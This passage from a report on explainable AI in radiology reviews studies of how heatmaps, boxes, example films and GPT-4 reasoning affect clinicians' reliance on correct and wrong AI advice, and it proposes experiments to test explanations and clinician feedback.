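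Experiments in which all the advice is correct can't detect over-reliance, because persuading physicians to accept the advice can only help them. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used this design to compare advice with and without marks on the X-ray.

### Text, heatmaps and both together

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) included wrong advice in their study. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were mostly not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 chest X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions, and judged whether a suggested finding was present. The suggestions were correct in 70% of cases. All four conditions used the same image classifier, but participants were told they were using four different systems.

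| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Ranked first (%) | Seconds per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0 | 43.1 |
| None | 2.98 | 14.4 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7 | 39.6 |

Participants also estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Despite their preference for text, when the advice was wrong their decisions were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone.

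Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, probably because of the same trade-off as in the invented example. Participants agreed with the system in 67.3% of cases when it gave a written reason and in 63.8% on average otherwise. The written reason made them more likely to accept wrong advice, but also more likely to accept correct advice that came with a poor explanation.

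Combining text with a heatmap worked best when correct advice had a mostly accurate explanation or wrong advice had a mostly inaccurate one. In those cases, clinicians' accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. In the other cases, explanations tended to mislead, and heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

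Kayser and colleagues call the combination the most useful type of explanation, but a hospital can't show it only in the cases where it helps, because that would require already knowing whether the AI's advice was correct. The stronger practical result is that adding a heatmap to a text explanation reduced over-reliance.

Three radiologists rated the explanations for factual accuracy, not faithfulness. Patient B's written reason, for example, would get a high rating because it is true of her film. The experiment combined two local explanations, so it also doesn't show what a global one would add.

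### A "global" explanation that was one example

A randomised experiment published in November 2024 seems to fill that gap, because it compared "local" with "global" explanations. In the experiment, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays.

The local explanation was a box on the patient's film. The explanation labelled global showed a typical film of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the system had found the two similar. In this report's terms, the second is an example-based local explanation, because it gives a reason for one answer. Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand, so neither could reveal anything about a real model.

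With correct advice, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases when they had a box and 85.3% when they had an example film. With wrong advice, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also spent about 19 seconds on the advice when they had a box, instead of 23.

Two of the eight films account for much of the benefit. When the advice was correct, accuracy on the rib fracture film was 64% with a box and 46% with an example. On the film showing a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), it was 97% and 80%. Without these two films, the overall gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. The fracture result, at least, makes sense, because a box marks where the physician should look for something small, while another patient's film doesn't.

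Physicians shown boxes also adopted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. But the type of explanation didn't significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. They seem to have relied more on boxes without noticing, so asking them would not have revealed the risk. Overall, physicians were right in about 76% of cases with boxes and 71% with examples. No group received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either type of explanation was better than none.

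### Written reasoning from a multimodal LLM

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from an actual multimodal LLM. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI support, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model.

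| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no advice (points) | Followed wrong advice with a wrong explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 30.6 |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65 (first choice) | 2.5 | 80.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists given this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this advantage may come from better advice, because prompting GPT-4 to reason gave it one more correct diagnosis in 20. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in a regression, but it was not significant when they kept only cases where the advice was equally good in all three formats.

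They conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with reasoning as with a plain diagnosis, although GPT-4 gave wrong advice with reasoning in only four cases. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which doesn't suggest they checked the reasoning closely.

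The radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so their opinions again didn't predict their performance. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so an explanation can improve decisions simply by persuading radiologists to follow the model more often. That wouldn't help in cases where the radiologist is the better judge.

### Who needs which explanation

A clinician, a hospital and a developer make different decisions, so they probably need different explanations.

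| User | Decision | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with one patient | Whether to accept this answer | Whether the film or the note decided it, which region mattered, and which causal tests failed |
| Hospital approving a model | Whether to use it, and for which patients | How often the note or a shortcut decides answers, by scanner and patient group |
| Developer fixing a fault | What to change in the model or its data | Cases that share the fault, the internal features involved, and the effect of changing them |

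This division is a proposal, since the experiments tested clinicians almost exclusively. Baskerville and colleagues organised their explanations by depth so that researchers could compare such groups, but they interviewed only radiologists. The radiologists valued the heatmap because it fitted their normal work, and the decision tree because it showed the staging logic. They wanted to choose how much detail to see, with more for difficult cases. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that concept plots may be more useful for regulatory evaluation than for daily reporting.

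A clinician may still need some global information. Patient B's doctor could learn that the "enlarged heart" feature depended on the note in 15% of earlier patients with similar notes. She would then have reason to check the film even if nobody had tested the feature on this patient. Once the causal tests show that the note determined this answer, the 15% figure adds little to her decision, but the hospital and the developer still need it.

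An experiment to measure what global explanations add would need four groups of clinicians: one given local explanations, one given global explanations, one given both and one given neither. The explanations should come from a real model and pass causal tests before clinicians see them. Some of the model's advice should be wrong, including in cases like Patient B's with a normal-sized heart, where the note leads the model to the wrong answer. The main result would be how often each group accepts correct and wrong advice.

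### Clinicians' feedback as a way to improve the model

AlSaad and colleagues proposed that clinicians comment on explanations and that developers use the comments to improve the model. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also called for human feedback, but they did not use the radiologists' comments to retrain their classifier. Baskerville and colleagues had no model to retrain because their system was a mock-up. The latter two studies therefore show what clinicians say about explanations, but they did not test whether using those comments improves a model.

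They also show why the comments could mislead a developer. If radiologists blame a confusing plot when the rule is faulty, the developer may redraw the plot and leave the rule in place. One radiologist in the muscle study wrote, "Not reliable: I disagree with what the AI is highlighting." A developer can't tell from that comment whether the classifier used the wrong area or the heatmap marked an area that the classifier didn't use. Retraining the classifier makes sense only in the first case.

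Clinicians may disagree with one another too. When the seven radiologists outlined the diseased muscle themselves, their average overlap with a senior colleague's outlines ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Training a model on all seven sets of corrections would give it conflicting instructions.

Developers could test feedback fairly by retraining two copies of the same model on the same 500 films and diagnoses, giving only one copy radiologists' marks on shortcuts such as surgical wires. They would then edit the wires out of new films from another hospital. Suppose this changes 30% of the original model's answers, 28% for the copy trained without marks and 10% for the copy trained with them. The marks would then have reduced the model's reliance on wires, provided that its diagnoses were at least as accurate.
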